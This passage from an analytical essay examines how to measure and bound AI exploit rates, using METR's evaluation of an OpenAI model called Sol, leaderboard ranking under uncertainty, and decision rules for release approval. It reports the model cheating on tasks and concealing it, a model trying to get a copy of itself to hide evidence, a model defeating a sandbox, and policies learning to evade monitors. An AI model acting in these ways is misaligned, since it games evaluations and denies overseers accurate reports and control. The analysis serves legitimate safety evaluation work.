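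The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with the cheating it had detected.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The first treatment is METR's standard method. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. Excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about the model, which is why the interval is so wide. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities.

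The 11.3-hour figure could be too high or too low, so it isn't a cautious minimum. Any cheating that METR missed still counts as success, which makes the figure too high. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, as Claude Opus 4.8 Max apparently could on most of the bugs it looked up. Counting all such runs as failures makes the figure too low. The confirmed cheating was enough to reject the score, but it doesn't show what the correct score would be.

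A customer who wants to know whether Sol can do a job should worry that missed exploits have inflated its score. A safety team that wants to show that a model lacks dangerous capabilities can tolerate an inflated score, because a model that scores below the danger level even with every exploit counted as a success probably lacks them. This argument does not work for Sol, because its estimate counted that way was over 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

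METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. Undetected exploits in those other benchmarks would have made Sol look more capable than it was, so they would not undermine this conclusion. However, deliberately poor work by Sol or a sudden break in the trend would undermine it.

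The evaluation also had non-statistical limits, since OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report under a confidentiality agreement. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Ranking policies

A lower measured rate doesn't establish that a policy is safer. Consider three policies whose exploit rates are only partly known.

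| Policy | Measured rate (lower bound) | Upper bound | Midpoint | Possible ranks, safest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 40% | 21% | 1 or 2 |
| B | 6% | 30% | 18% | 1 or 2 |
| C | 45% | 60% | 52.5% | 3 |

The evidence doesn't show whether A or B is safer, because A's true rate could be 3% while B's is 20%, or 35% while B's is 8%. A has the lower measured rate, but B's range has the lower midpoint. The evidence does show that C is the worst of the three, since even its lower bound is above the others' upper bounds.

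Ameur and colleagues propose this rule for leaderboards. One policy ranks above another only if the worst value in its range is better than the best value in the other's. Each policy gets a set of possible ranks instead of a single place. They tested the rule in 1,000 simulations in which the true values lay slightly away from the midpoints of the ranges. The sets contained every policy's true rank in all 1,000 simulations, while rankings based on midpoints never got the complete order right.

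As with a trend over time, knowing the minimum share of exploits that the reference recognises could show whether A or B is safer. If the reference raises no false alarms, B's true rate is at least 6%. If it also recognises more than a third of A's exploits, A's true rate is below 6%, so A is safer.

Sampling error can also create false differences, especially when tasks come in groups. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems tested on 40 software projects with ten tasks each. Treating all 400 tasks as independent led to the false conclusion that at least one system was better than another in 18.8% of the simulations. Accounting for the similarity between tasks from the same project reduced this to 3.5%.

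Saying that exploitation has fallen means comparing the exploit rates of two policies from different times. The claim is secure if the upper bound on the newer policy's rate is below the lower bound on the older policy's rate. A fall in the measured rate alone doesn't establish this.

METR goes further and argues that a fall could be a bad sign. Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly overt, which reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as a systematic pursuit of power. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR adds that a test before release can't rule out such evasion, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal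 systems.

No evidence could refute this argument if overt faults and their absence both counted as reasons for concern. Assessors can avoid this problem by looking at why the faults disappeared. If a developer removed an exploit by penalising everything a monitor flagged, the policy may have learned only to avoid the monitor. The improvement is more believable if the policy also exploited planted flaws less often, when the developer had never used those flaws in training and the policy had no sign that they were tests. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* accordingly asks assessors to examine whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment.

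### What could justify approval

The most direct basis for approving a policy is an upper bound on its exploit rate that is below the tolerance. Such a bound requires evidence about coverage, but that evidence may not exist for a policy that surpasses every available reference.

Developers can avoid the problem by using only certified outputs. In the earlier example, a developer could release the 700 certified outputs and hold back the other 300. If the certificates are correct, the exploit rate among the released outputs is zero, even if all 300 withheld outputs are exploits. If only 90% of the certificates are correct, up to 70 of the released outputs (10%) could be exploits.

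With this approach, the developer discards up to 240 legitimate outputs or pays someone to examine them. It also protects only against bad outputs, not against what an agent does while producing them. An agent could break into a server to find a proof, and the proof would still pass Lean's checks. A developer who relies on certificates therefore also has to control the agent's environment.

The third option is to limit the harm that an unrecognised exploit could do. Suppose an agent works on a disposable copy of a program, with no network access, and the worst an exploit can do is waste $10 of computing time. Then the developer can lose at most $10,000 on 1,000 outputs, even if every one is an exploit. A developer that can afford this loss does not need to know the exploit rate.

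OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes several layers of protection of this kind, including sandboxes during research, close monitoring when employees use a model, and safeguards that block harmful actions. Some layers depend more than others on recognising an exploit. Removing network access stops exploits whether or not they are recognised, provided the policy can't restore it. A monitor stops only the exploits it detects, so its coverage is unknown, like that of any other reference. A sandbox no longer limits harm if the policy can defeat it, as OpenAI's unreleased model did. One question in METR's guidance is whether a developer's internal agents could do serious harm without getting caught.

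OpenAI's approval of GPT-5.6 rested on something closer to this option than to an upper bound on exploitation. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published 13 days after METR's report, treats Sol and two smaller models as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. Under its framework, OpenAI can't deploy a model at this level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and the card presents safeguards as meeting that condition. This is a reasonable form of argument for a model that cheats as often as Sol did. Its strength depends on whether the safeguards would hold against exploits nobody has recognised, and on what "sufficiently" means.

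### Rules for deciding with a partly known rate

Sometimes a developer has to decide before the evidence settles the question. Statisticians and economists have proposed several rules for choosing when only the range of a quantity is known. The worst-case rule picks the choice whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, picks the choice whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest. Charles Manski, the economist whose work the earlier bound on infection rates draws on, has often favoured minimax regret.

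Suppose the policy brings an average benefit of $1 per output and each exploit costs $4. The policy is worth using if fewer than 25% of its outputs are exploits, so 25% is the tolerance. The true rate is still between 6% and 30%.

| Choice | Result if the true rate is 6% | Result if it is 30% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Gain of 76 cents per output | Loss of 20 cents per output | 20 cents |
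| Withhold | Nothing | Nothing | 76 cents |

Approving loses at most 20 cents and withholding loses nothing, so the worst-case rule leads to withholding. But if the true rate is 6%, withholding gives up 76 cents of benefit per output. Approving falls short of the better choice by at most 20 cents, so minimax regret leads to approval.

When harm is proportional to the number of exploits, an auditor using the worst-case rule approves a policy only if the tolerance is above the upper bound, here 30%, while one using minimax regret approves it if the tolerance is above the midpoint of the range, here 18%. At a tolerance of 10%, both would withhold approval. If the reviewers had certified nothing, the upper bound would be 100% and the midpoint 53%, so an auditor using minimax regret would also withhold approval at any realistic tolerance. The choice of rule matters most when the auditor already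 has a fairly good upper bound.

Manski has also shown that when a planner can divide people between two treatments and doesn't know which is better, minimax regret generally leads to using both. The equivalent here would be to give the policy only part of the work. The share that makes the largest regret as small as possible is:

share = (tolerance − lower bound) / (upper bound − lower bound)

For a tolerance of 25%, this is 19 / 24, or about 79% of the work. For a tolerance of 10%, it is 4 / 24, or about 17%. This resembles a staged release, which may also reveal some missed exploits through their consequences.

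The calculation assumes that a policy doing 17% of the work can do only 17% of the damage. This is reasonable for bugs in ordinary software but false for an agent that could steal a company's passwords in a single run, since giving it fewer runs might only delay the theft. If nobody can put a limit on the damage from an exploit, the possible regret from approving the policy has no limit either, so minimax regret also leads to withholding approval.

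### Would anything ever pass?

An objection to demanding an upper bound is that nobody has a good one for the exploit rate of a frontier model doing open-ended work. Developers who took the demand literally would never release anything. People would lose the benefits of new models and still face the risk of exploits, because they would keep using older models whose exploit rates also have no known upper bound.

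Suppose the best estimate is that the old model exploits its grader in 10% of accepted outputs and the new one in 5%. On these estimates, replacing the old model would halve the number of exploits. A developer that refuses to switch because the new model's rate could conceivably be 100% is holding it to a standard that the old model never met. People routinely choose medicines, bridges and employees using estimates that could be wrong, and METR used its best judgement about Sol when the direct measurement failed.

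Competition strengthens the objection, because a cautious developer that releases nothing may leave its customers to a less cautious one. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* states that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly.

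Approval doesn't always require an upper bound on the exploit rate. A developer can instead use certified outputs, or restrict the policy to work in which an unrecognised exploit would do little harm. Many useful products could be approved this way, such as a coding assistant that can't reach the network and whose changes a user can undo. Requiring an upper bound in the remaining cases would mainly block uses in which the developer can neither recognise exploits nor limit their consequences.

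Best estimates of exploit rates are also likely to be too low. An estimate for a bridge may be too high or too low, because the bridge doesn't adapt to the inspection. But when training penalises the exploits that people recognise, the ones that remain are disproportionately those they don't. The estimate that the new model halves the exploit rate would then be least reliable in the case that matters, where the new model's exploits are harder to see.

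Basing release decisions on measured rates also rewards poor auditing. Suppose the tolerance is 5% and a policy's true exploit rate is 10%. An audit with 80% coverage would find 8% and block the release, while an audit with 30% coverage would find 3% and let it through. A developer under commercial pressure would have a strong incentive to prefer the second audit. If approval instead required an upper bound below 5%, a weak audit would make approval harder to get.

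These replies don't justify the same standard for every use. For a coding assistant with limited access, the developer can observe and correct the harm from a wrong estimate, so acting on the best estimate is sensible, and minimax regret gives a similar answer. For an agent that runs a company's servers or trains the next model, one missed exploit could do irreversible damage. The expected benefit would have to be very large to justify taking that risk because of a low measured rate, and a developer who believes it is that large should state the coverage they are assuming, so that others can judge whether it is plausible.
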